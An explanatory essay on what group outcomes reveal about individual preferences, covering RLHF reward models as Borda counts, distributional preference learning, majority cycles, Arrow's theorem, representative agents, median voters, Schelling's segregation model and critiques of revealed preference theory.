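Companies that train language models face a similar problem with many more people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A program fits one reward function to all the raters' picks, using the Boltzmann rule for two options (the Bradley–Terry model). The language model then learns to give answers that score well on that function. The data usually don't record which rater made which pick.

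In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that this procedure ranks answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule. With four candidates, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second, 1 to their third and none to their last. A candidate's total reflects how often voters prefer that candidate to a randomly chosen rival, and we can compute the same quantity for answers.

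Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the reward function r fits the data as well as possible, the average win rate it predicts for each answer y equals the actual one:

Borda(y) = average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each answer any score. It does not assume that the raters agree or that the Bradley–Terry model describes them correctly.

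*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader, who want summaries of different lengths. The upper rows of the table show how much each type values each length, and the win rates follow from those values.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who loves long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
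| Reader who loves short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader who slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Win rate if readers always pick what they prefer | 42% | 67% | 42% |
| Win rate if readers choose with Boltzmann noise (β = 1) | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium has the lowest average value but the highest win rate. When readers always pick what they prefer, the fitted reward for medium is 0.69 points above the other two. No reader has exactly those preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the user such a reward describes "mythical". The mild liking for Ana's vase similarly belongs to no real person.

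It is debatable whether the Borda count is a bad rule. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours widely acceptable answers over ones that please a narrow majority, while its critics complain that it rewards bland answers. The rule also gives little weight to how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from hearing about the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it is worth 1.2 points on average, but an answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

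Raters may have a reason to lie, as voters do under the Borda count. If the readers who love long summaries and those who love short ones both claimed to like medium ones least, medium's win rate among consistent readers would fall from 67% to 33%, and long and short would tie for first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value if differences between raters amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer. They also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, even unlimited ones. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility to a broad class of noisy raters, and one of their proofs uses a version of Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules. Halpern and colleagues give a simple example. If everyone is indifferent between two answers, each wins half the time. The same happens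 if the raters split evenly into two fiercely opposed camps, so, as in the thermostat problem, agreement and conflict produce the same data.

### When the conditions fail

*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, warns that the Borda result may not hold exactly in deployed systems, for example because the people collecting comparisons may include too many long or controversial answers.

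The choice of answers to compare can change which one ranks first. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Someone then adds a clumsy paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B beats its paraphrase every time, so its win rate rises from 40% to 70%. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which easily produce many versions of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to others, but a designer has to decide what counts as similar.

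Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents and asked whether the Borda ranking would change if some options appeared in comparisons more often than others. It changed for 306 questions, and the top option changed for 136. Collecting more data would not remove this effect.

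Real reward functions also can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters determine every score. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward function with this limitation can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers, which a true Borda count never does.

### Learning a spread instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the program estimates a range of possible values for each answer. One version gives each answer a bell curve with its own mean and width. The categorical version spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. A wide spread is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects how people value the answer.

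The method was tested on a public dataset in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the bell-curve version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method therefore detected the conflict without any labels showing which instruction each rater had followed.

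Siththaranjan and colleagues then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward function scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions score each answer near the bottom of its range of scores instead of at the average.

| Reward function | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
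|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the caution, since both versions did worse than the standard method when they used average scores. Caution makes sense when a wide spread means a helpful answer may also be dangerous, but it is less obviously right when the spread means two groups want different things. The experiment mixed two sets of instructions and did not test that case. The spread also doesn't show who belongs to which group.

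### Keeping track of who chose

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms the diagnosis and examines how much more information a program needs. Gölz and colleagues compare the best average value a language model could achieve with what it achieves in the worst case. If raters choose very reliably (a large β), the best average can be about β times what a model trained with RLHF achieves, or more. Nash learning, an alternative, reduces this ratio to about β/2. It trains the model to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any rival, and lets it vary its answers when majority preferences are circular. No method can guarantee a lower ratio from one comparison per rater. These worst-case ratios don't measure how badly any actual model serves its users.

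*The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents a method that recovers the ranking by average value without identifying the types of rater, but it relies on the assumption that tastes vary symmetrically around the average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead studies rules under which no rater gains by lying about their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen rater decides for everyone.

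Shirali and colleagues show that a program with comparisons from every type of rater on every pair of answers can use the unanimous verdicts to learn which answer has the higher average reward. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours one answer over the other depend on the sum of the types' reward differences, so strong preferences count for more. In the summary example, the three noisy readers agree about short and medium summaries only 9% of the time, but when they do, they favour short by 2.7 to 1, in line with the averages. With three simulated types of rater, training on unanimous verdicts raised a reward function's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test cases. The method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons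 and reliably finds the best average must also discard these disagreements.

Even knowing only that two picks came from the same rater can help, because a program can then estimate how widely raters differ. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct part of the error. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common each is. A designer could then choose openly between maximizing the average and, say, protecting the worst-off. These methods require knowing which choices came from the same person, and a thermostat reading doesn't show that.

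## Can a group's arrangement be read as the choice of a single person?

A fitted reward can describe a rater who doesn't exist, but it would still be useful if the group behaved as consistently as one person. An observer could then attribute preferences to "the household" and predict its next choice without asking who wanted what.

Ana, Ben and Chloe have a spare room that could become a studio, a dining room or a guest room. They rank the three uses differently:

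| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Studio | Dining room | Guest room |
| Ben | Dining room | Guest room | Studio |
| Chloe | Guest room | Studio | Dining room |

The tenants decide by majority, voting on two options at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer the studio to the dining room, Ana and Ben prefer the dining room to the guest room, and Ben and Chloe prefer the guest room to the studio. Every tenant has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences are circular. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle, or the Condorcet paradox.

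The result therefore depends on the order of the votes:

| First vote | Second vote | The room becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dining room beats guest room | Studio beats dining room | a studio |
| Guest room beats studio | Dining room beats guest room | a dining room |
| Studio beats dining room | Guest room beats studio | a guest room |

The option that skips the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can get their favourite. If the stranger finds an easel in the room and knows all three rankings, he can work out that the first vote was between the dining room and the guest room, and that Ana probably set the order. He can't conclude that the group prefers a studio, because two of the three tenants would rather have a guest room. If he doesn't know the rankings, he can't tell this outcome from one in which all three wanted a studio. His inference about Ana also assumes that everyone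 voted sincerely. If Ben had voted strategically, he would have backed the guest room in the first vote to avoid the studio.

Cycles occur only when people disagree in a particular way. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, or 5.6% if all are equally likely. Real rankings are not random, and the Regenwetter Decision Making Lab, which compares voting theory with survey and ballot data, has questioned how much cycles matter in practice.

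### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule would do better. He proved that, with at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a complete and consistent group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings.
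- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each member ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

Majority voting fails the first condition, as the tenants' rankings show. Letting Ana decide everything satisfies the first three conditions but fails the last. The Borda count fails independence, so a clumsy paraphrase of one answer could change the ranking of two others. *Aggregation* notes that the Borda count meets a weaker version of independence, in which the ranking of two options may also depend on how many options each voter places between them. The Borda count gives a three-way tie for the spare room, with 3 points for each use.

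By Arrow's theorem, no rule that meets his conditions turns every set of rankings into one consistent group ranking, so the stranger can't assume that a group ranking lies behind the room. But many groups do have a consistent ranking, and the theorem doesn't stop the stranger from learning about the tenants' preferences from the room's state. Suppose the tenants can change the room only by unanimous agreement, and it has stayed a studio through several house meetings. Then for every other use, there is probably at least one tenant who doesn't prefer it to the studio.

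Arrow's conditions also use only rankings. If an observer can compare how strongly different people feel, a weighted sum of their utilities always gives a consistent group ranking, and the economists' model of Pareto weights relies on this. *Public policy recommendation by optimizing an unknown social welfare function* likewise assumes that a group implicitly maximises some function of its members' utilities, and estimates that function from the group's votes. But the estimate also requires the members' individual preferences, which the stranger doesn't have.

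### Crowds that resemble one person

Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, criticise the common practice of testing theories of individual decisions on pooled data. They warn that even if every member of a population satisfies one theory, the group may collectively appear to satisfy a competing one. They argue that larger samples and replications can't detect or repair this error because it comes from the pooling. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, explain that Chen and colleagues' example was choices between sooner and later rewards. The warning applies to two standard statistical models, probit and logit, the second of which is also called the Boltzmann rule.

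A household of two is enough to show the problem. Suppose Ana multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.9 for each year she has to wait, and Ben multiplies it by 0.5. They can have a shared benefit worth 10 points, or wait one more year for one worth 13. Ana always prefers to wait, because 13 × 0.9 is 11.7. Ben never does, because 13 × 0.5 is 6.5. The household chooses whichever has the higher average value:

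| | 10 points | 13 points, a year later | Household's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller benefit is available now | 10.00 | 9.10 | take 10 |
| The smaller benefit is ten years away | 1.75 | 2.04 | wait for 13 |

The household is impatient today but plans to be patient in ten years. If it repeats the calculation then, it will abandon that plan. Psychologists call this pattern present bias. An observer who treated the household as one person would conclude that this person was present-biased, although neither Ana nor Ben is. The pattern appears because benefits ten years away are worth almost nothing to Ben, so Ana's patience mostly determines the household's choice about that period.

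Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if people differ at all in their patience, every Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities is either inconsistent over time or makes one of them a dictator. In their experiments, three quarters of the participants who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. *Decreasing impatience* (2021) shows that a group of people who each discount at a constant rate can reproduce any pattern in which impatience declines with delay, so one can't tell from the pattern alone whether it came from one biased person or several consistent ones.

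Data on real choices can be similarly ambiguous. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which people chose between snacks. They picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If one person with Boltzmann noise had made all these choices, the first two figures would imply 88% for the third. The lower figure could mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but it could also come from a population of perfectly consistent people with different rankings: 58% preferring KitKat, then M&M's, then fruit snacks; 23% preferring fruit snacks, then KitKat, then M&M's; 16% preferring fruit snacks, then M&M's, then KitKat; and 3% preferring KitKat, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

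Si presents this as only one possible population, and others fit equally well. Nobody in Si's population ranks M&M's first, but the same three percentages would result if 10% of people ranked M&M's first, fruit snacks second and KitKat third, and the other four groups made up 48%, 23%, 6% and 13%. Even if an analyst knows that every individual is consistent, the pooled choices don't show how many people have each ranking.

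Si's method slightly softens Chen and colleagues' warning, because it can sometimes distinguish a mixed population from a confused individual. It tests whether the observed percentages could be a weighted average of the choices of consistent people. Suppose 90% of choices favour A over B, 90% favour B over C, and only 60% favour A over C. If everyone always followed their own ranking, at least 80% would have to prefer A to C, so no mix of consistent people could produce these figures. Si proves that this remains true even if Boltzmann-style noise is added to their choices. However, one person who finds A and C hard to compare could produce them.

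The opposite case is the tenants' cycle on a larger scale, in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single ranking explains this, but three equal groups, each with its own ranking, do. In the snack experiment and another on judging the similarity of images, Si found that differences between people explained the results better than the difficulty of the comparisons did.

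Another mistake is to assemble a typical person from separate averages. Regenwetter and colleagues examine cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's influential account of risky choice. Its best-known finding, based on a median estimate of 2.25, is that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Regenwetter and colleagues invented seven people whose median values matched all five of the theory's published parameters and six of the published median answers. The weight each person gave to losses relative to gains ranged from 0.001 to 9.95, and each was an exception to at least one of the theory's famous patterns.

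The tenants' living room could mislead the stranger in the same way. Suppose Ana dislikes the rug, Ben the lamp and Chloe the blinds, and each of them likes the other two things. Every object has a two-thirds majority, but no tenant would have chosen all three. With more objects, the gap between support for each one and support for the whole set can widen. If 75% of people like each of four objects, anywhere from 0% to 75% could like all four. In experiments on political choice, *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* found that many participants decided by a single attribute. The paper warns against treating the average effects of all the attributes as a description of a typical participant, because that participant would seem to weigh every attribute.

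### The representative consumer

Economists have often modelled a whole market as one shopper, the *representative consumer*. Two shoppers are enough to show why this can fail. Ana and Ben each have €12 a week for hot drinks. Ana buys six packets of tea, then spends the rest on coffee, and Ben buys six packets of coffee, then spends the rest on tea.

| Prices per packet | Ana buys | Ben buys | Together |
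|---|---|---|---|
| Tea €2, coffee €1 | 6 tea | 3 tea, 6 coffee | 9 tea, 6 coffee |
| Tea €1, coffee €2 | 6 tea, 3 coffee | 6 coffee | 6 tea, 9 coffee |

The household buys more tea when tea is expensive. Each week it spends €24, when it could have bought the other week's basket for €21. A single shopper who did this would violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because each week they would have passed over an affordable basket that they chose in the other week. Ana's and Ben's purchases each satisfy the axiom.

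In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that a market's total demand can violate some of the most important standard conditions on demand, including the weak axiom of revealed preference, even when each consumer's demand satisfies them (Jackson and Yariv, 2018, *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*). A violation in the total is therefore no evidence that any individual consumer violates the conditions.

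The economist W. M. Gorman had earlier identified when a group's purchases can be treated as the choices of one shopper, however income is distributed. Everyone must spend an extra euro in the same way, even if their starting baskets differ. The two tenants don't meet this condition, since Ana would spend an extra euro on coffee and Ben would spend it on tea.

Jackson and Yariv address a slightly different question. They show that a mixed population usually can't have a representative with the same type of preferences as its members. Suppose Ana and Ben share a reward, and Ana's relative risk aversion is always 0.2 while Ben's is always 0.8. Relative risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their money. If the household maximises the sum of their utilities, its risk aversion is 0.5 for a reward of 1 but only 0.24 for a reward of 100, so it lacks the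 constant risk aversion that both members have. When everyone has their own allocation, a representative of this kind exists only if utility rises in a straight line with what people receive, which rules out most utility functions economists use.

The thermostat in the previous section was an unusually easy case because the household behaved exactly like one person who likes 20 degrees. Even then, the description works only while the household stays the same. If Ana, who likes 18, moves out, Ben turns the thermostat up to the 22 he prefers, but the imaginary person would leave it at 20. The economist Alan Kirman similarly objected in 1992 that a representative agent may react to a change differently from the people it represents, and he concluded that economists should abandon the concept.

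### When the median decides

Majority cycles can't occur if the options lie on a line and everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite and prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on pairs of temperatures, and their favourites are 18, 22 and 24 degrees. Ben and Chloe prefer 22 to anything colder, and Ana and Ben prefer it to anything warmer, so 22 beats every alternative, whatever the order of the votes. With an odd number of voters, the winner is always the median favourite, and economists call the person who holds it the *median voter*.

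If the stranger knows that the tenants vote and that their preferences are single-peaked, he can infer from a reading of 22 that at least two tenants have favourites of 22 or more and at least two have favourites of 22 or less, so somebody's favourite is exactly 22. He can't tell whose it is. He also can't tell how far the other favourites are from 22, because Chloe's could be 30 without changing the result. If the household instead took an equal average, everyone's favourite would affect the reading, which would be 21.3. The stranger therefore has to know how the group decides before he can interpret the number.

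The median voter can also look more powerful than they are. If every vote ends at Ben's favourite temperature, it is because his preference lies between those of his flatmates, but an observer might conclude that he runs the flat. If Chloe moved out and her replacement liked 16 degrees, Ana would be in the middle and the dial would go to 18, even though Ben's vote would count for as much as before.

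The median rule also helps the stranger because nobody gains by lying about their favourite. Gibbard's theorem shows that most voting rules lack this property when preferences can take any form. Osborne (2025), in *Collective choice with privately-known preferences*, finds that reasonable rules for private preferences generally exist only if some option always beats every other by majority.

The tenants' rankings of uses for the spare room aren't single-peaked. Rankings of three options are single-peaked only if nobody ranks one of the options last, so that it can go in the middle when the three are placed on a line. Ana ranks the guest room last, Ben the studio and Chloe the dining room. If Chloe swapped her second and third choices, nobody would rank the dining room last. It would then beat both other uses under every order of votes, so Ana would lose her control over the result.

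The single-line assumption is demanding, and some disputes clearly don't satisfy it. Suppose the three tenants vote on how to divide a €90 refund and each wants as much as possible. For any division, there is another that takes money from one tenant and gives some to each of the other two, who will both vote for it. Every division can be outvoted, so the final one again depends on when the voting stopped or who controlled the agenda.

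Near-agreement also makes a group easier to interpret. If two of the three tenants rank the studio first, it wins under every order, though we can't tell from the result what the third tenant wants. Agreement helps even when people make mistakes. Suppose everybody prefers the studio to the guest room, but each person independently votes for it only 73% of the time. A majority of three voters chooses the studio 82% of the time, and a majority of eleven 95%. The group's decision is then better evidence of what each member wants than that member's own vote. Regenwetter and colleagues agree that the most common choice in pooled data is informative when everyone shares the same underlying preference, but it is difficult to know whether they do.

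The rule is also hard to know, especially in a home, where people may never have agreed on one. *Interpreting the Will of the People* reports an experiment in which participants combined other people's rankings into a group decision. Few followed the majority, and most gave extra weight to compromise options. An observer who assumed that the tenants had taken a vote could mistake a compromise for what most of them wanted.

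### Committees with changing members

A series of decisions by overlapping groups can reveal much more about the members' preferences than a single decision. In *Vote revelation*, Gomberg (2012) imagines a Western analyst watching the Soviet Politburo. The analyst doesn't see individual votes, but reads the decisions in *Pravda* and learns who belongs to the committee from who stands on Lenin's Mausoleum during parades. One decision reveals very little, since almost any result is compatible with some set of members' preferences.

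Gomberg studies *sincere scoring*. Each member gives each option a score, the committee chooses the option with the highest total, and members don't change their scores according to who else is present. With two options, only the difference between a member's two scores matters. Suppose the tenants discuss the spare room at three meetings, with only the studio and the guest room on the table:

| Present | Decision |
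|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Guest room |
| Ben and Chloe | Guest room |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | Studio |

The stranger can learn what all three tenants want without seeing any of them choose alone. Adding Chloe to the first meeting changes the choice from a guest room to a studio, so she must favour the studio. Adding Ana to the second meeting does the same, so she must favour it too. Ben must favour the guest room, or he and Ana would have chosen the studio. His score difference must also be larger in size than either Ana's or Chloe's, but smaller than theirs combined. Differences of 2 for Ana, 2 for Chloe and −3 for Ben would fit.

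As with the thermostat, the observer still can't tell whether Ben's number is the largest because Ben cares more or has more power. Gomberg points out that, with two options, scoring is equivalent to a weighted majority vote in which the observer sees neither the preferences nor the weights.

The stranger can at least check whether sincere scoring is plausible. If two groups with no members in common both choose the studio, the combined group must choose it too. Gomberg uses a five-person example to show that passing this check isn't enough. The complete test for two options compares two lists of committees, where each person appears as often on one list as on the other. Under sincere scoring, both lists have the same total score difference between the options, so the committees on one list can't all choose the studio while those on the other all choose the guest room. Gomberg proves that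 committees' decisions are compatible with sincere scoring exactly when they never produce this contradiction, with a slight extension to cover ties.

A similar test works for three options. Suppose three panels of residents choose the studio, the dining room and the guest room respectively. When the same group of newcomers joins each panel separately, the first panel switches to the dining room, the second to the guest room and the third to the studio. The newcomers would have to score the dining room above the studio, the guest room above the dining room, and the studio above the guest room. Total scores can't form a cycle like this, although pairwise majorities can. So if the panels did score the options, somebody must have changed their scores depending on who else was there. They might have voted strategically, learned something from the other members, or cared about what those members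 wanted, and the decisions alone don't show which.

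## Does living with an arrangement show that a person prefers it?

People may live with an arrangement without preferring it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have kept the same house rules for two years and nobody has complained or moved out. The rules may suit them, but they may also live with the rules because of what the others do, because they see no alternative, or because they have stopped wanting one. Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, points out that economists use the single concept of preference to explain behaviour, to define welfare and to define rationality, so "they live with it" easily becomes "they prefer it" and then "it is good for them".

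### Two heaters on one bill

Ana and Ben each have an electric heater in their own bedroom. Running one for an evening adds €4 to a bill they split equally, and each values a warm bedroom at €3 an evening. The table shows each person's gain or loss in euros, with Ana's first.

| | Ben's heater off | Ben's heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's heater off | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| Ana's heater on | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

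Ana is €1 better off with her heater on, whatever Ben does, because she gets all of the warmth and pays half of the cost. The same is true of Ben, so both heaters run, and both tenants end up €1 worse off than if both heaters were off. Game theorists call this structure a *prisoner's dilemma*. It is a harder problem than the two padlocks in the kitchen, because each tenant gains by breaking an agreement about the heaters, whereas neither would have a reason to stop pooling food once they had started.

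A stranger who found both heaters running and assumed that one person lived there and paid the bill would conclude that this person values a warm bedroom at €4 or more, even though neither tenant values one that highly.

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) used the prisoner's dilemma to attack the idea that behaviour reveals preferences, and his argument also covers cases where people cooperate. Suppose Ana and Ben both leave their heaters off because each thinks it unfair to run up a bill for the other. Their tastes have not changed, and each would still be €1 better off with their own heater on. But an observer who knows how they split the bill would infer that each values the warmth at less than the €2 it would cost them, which understates its value. By acting as if they had different preferences, they get a result that is better according to their real ones. If they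 followed their own interests instead of a rule of fairness, their behaviour would overstate the value of warmth.

The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects examples of this kind. On his view, the numbers in the table are only a record of choices. To fill them in, we ask what Ana would do if she knew that Ben's heater was off, and then if she knew it was on. If she would switch hers on in either case, we write larger numbers in the "on" row, and it is then a tautology that she runs her heater. If she leaves it off, we wrote down the wrong table and she was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

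Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts the last point, since the numbers are supposed to include everything that motivates a player. But he denies that the players' choices in a game could supply the numbers. An observer sees only the outcome that occurs, which leaves the other cells empty. The players also never choose between whole outcomes. Asking what Ana would do if she already knew Ben's decision replaces the game with a different one. If we allow imaginary choices of that kind, we could equally ask her to choose between both heaters on and both heaters off, and she would choose both off.

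Whether Sen's cooperative tenants are a counterexample depends on what "preference" means. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that economists should use the word for a person's ranking of alternatives based on everything they consider relevant, including moral commitments. In this sense Ana does prefer leaving her heater off, and her behaviour shows it. But from this the stranger learns only that Ana ranks "off" above "on" in this household, all things considered, and not how much she likes warmth or what she would do if she had a separate bill.

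### Mild preferences and separate neighbourhoods

The same gap between choices and outcomes can appear across a whole town. Around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling introduced a model in which residents who would be content in a mixed neighbourhood can end up in separate ones. The version in his *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) uses a chessboard and coins. Dimes and pennies represent two groups of residents, and a coin's neighbours are the coins, at most eight, on the squares that touch its own. Each resident wants more than a third of their neighbours to be from their own group, which means at least one of one or two neighbours, two of three to five, and three of six to eight. A coin that doesn't meet this condition moves to the nearest vacant square where it would, and the moves continue until no coin needs to move.

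Suppose dimes and pennies alternate like the colours of the board, with the four corners empty. Most coins away from the edge have four neighbours of their own kind out of eight, and most of those on the edge have two out of five. All 60 coins are content, so the mixed board is stable. Every coin is also content if all the dimes are on the left half and all the pennies are on the right. The average share of neighbours of the same kind is about 47% on the mixed board and about 90% on the divided one, although the coins' preferences are the same on both.

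The mixed arrangement is fragile. If a single coin leaves the middle of the second row, two coins on the edge behind it are left with one like neighbour out of four, which is too few under Schelling's rule, so both are due to move. When a coin moves, its old neighbours of the same kind lose a like neighbour and its new neighbours of the other kind gain an unlike one, so one departure can set off others. Schelling took 20 coins off the alternating board at random, put five back in random places, and then moved the coins that had too few like neighbours. Large blocks of a single kind formed. The preferences assigned to the coins did not call for this much separation, and no coin could have prevented it by staying where it was.

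The result depends on how many like neighbours a coin needs to stay put. If one out of eight were enough, removing a few coins would rarely disturb the mixed board, but if each coin needed more than half, the board would be unstable from the start. Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend showed in 2007 that separation can arise even when every resident likes an evenly mixed neighbourhood best.

Someone who read the divided board as a preference would conclude that residents want neighbours who are nearly all like themselves, when they would accept just over a third. The board also can't show whether they were ever content in a mixed neighbourhood, since that depends on the board's history. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and income differences, which also divide cities, and did not claim that mild preferences explain actual segregation. A map on which two groups live apart may therefore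 reflect strong preferences, mild ones, or the wishes of landlords and lenders who kept some people out. The people kept out might have been happy to live anywhere on the map.

### What people think they can choose

A choice among poor options shows only which of those options the person prefers. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, retells an example from the writer Tom Slee. Two friends are walking in remote country when one falls down a well, and the other offers to throw down a rope for $1,000,000. By agreeing to pay, the friend in the well shows that he prefers paying to dying, though he would rather have had the rope for free or not have fallen in.

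Options can also disappear without anyone removing them. Stafford's second example, from the economist George Akerlof, is the sale of used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, and would pay up to $14,000 for a good one and $10,000 for a bad one. Owners want at least those same amounts. A buyer who thinks a car is equally likely to be good or bad would offer $12,000, but only owners of bad cars would accept. Buyers realise this and offer $10,000, so only bad cars are sold. Someone with a complete record of the sales would see no sign that anyone wanted a good car, although buyers would have paid $4,000 more for one.

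People choose among the options they believe they have, and they can be wrong about what those are. Suppose Chloe wrongly thinks the landlord has locked the thermostat dial. She sits in a jumper at 19 degrees, and an observer who knows that the dial turns freely concludes that she likes 19. Hausman uses cases like this to argue that a choice reveals a preference only in combination with the person's beliefs, so a preference cannot simply be a pattern of choices.

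Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that such cases refute only a careless way of describing the options. She accepts a "limited mentalism", in which the observer may refer to people's beliefs when listing their options. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, quotes her two conditions for describing the options. The description should fit the person's beliefs about which actions are available and what they lead to. It should also include any feature of the situation that the person notices and that would change their choice. On this account, Chloe never rejected a warmer room, because she did not see turning up the heating as an option.

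The second condition deals with Erna, the guest who declines the last apple but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices are inconsistent if we describe her options as "apple" and "no apple", but not if we describe them as "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking one of two". *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, by Hédoin, reports that newer defenders of the theory consider Sen's arguments harmless to it.

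Beck is not convinced, and asks why the description should include that the fruit is the last piece but not the colour of the plate. The obvious answer is that Erna cares about one and not the other. But then the second condition relies on her preferences, which the theory was supposed to infer from her choices. Hausman adds that we usually have to know something about what people want to work out what they believe, so an observer who refers to beliefs is already relying on mental preferences.

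Schwarz describes a different difficulty in *Objects of revealed preference*. There is no obvious place to stop adding detail to the description of an option. Someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may be saving the banana for a friend, or may always take whatever is on the left. To allow for every possibility, we would have to describe the option as something like "taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when a banana was also on offer". No two choices would then involve the same option, so the method could not compare them. Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care only about the goods they end up with, which is often false.

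Schwarz also objects that people are often unsure about their options. Suppose a warmer room is worth 4 points to Chloe, and the effort of getting up to try the dial takes away 1. If she is 80% sure that the dial is locked, her expected gain from trying is 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2, so she stays seated. If she is only 70% sure, the gain is 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2, so she gets up. She wants warmth equally in both cases. A description of her options that either includes or excludes the warmer room can't capture this, but decision theorists can handle it by assigning a probability to each possibility.

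Thoma's defence works better as an account of what economists mean by "preference" than as a method for the stranger. To apply her second condition, an observer has to know how the person would behave both with and without a feature. Beck makes a related point using Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. An observer who sees only ordinary mornings will record a preference for coffee over tea that fits every choice so far, but will wrongly predict coffee on the day of the next meeting. The stranger is in a similar position, because the state of a flat reflects only one set of circumstances.

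### Issues nobody raises

Chloe pays a third of the rent for the smallest bedroom. This has never come up at a house meeting, so there is no vote to show what she thinks about it.

Political scientists argued over this kind of silence in the 1960s and 1970s. Robert Dahl had studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by recording who got their way in disputed public decisions. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses disputes that never reach a decision. They argued that a group also has power if it can limit public debate to issues that do not threaten it, by influencing procedures, institutions, or ideas about what is proper to discuss. They describe a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or doubts that anyone would support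 him. The minutes of that meeting would not show whether he opposed the policy or was happy with it.

Dahl's defenders asked how anyone could study events that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz eventually answered, cautiously, that researchers could look for grievances that people hold but don't raise in public. For example, Chloe may have complained about the rent to her sister, who could tell the stranger about it even though it isn't in the minutes. If a researcher finds no grievances, even hidden ones, Bachrach and Baratz say the researcher must presume that people agree with how things are.

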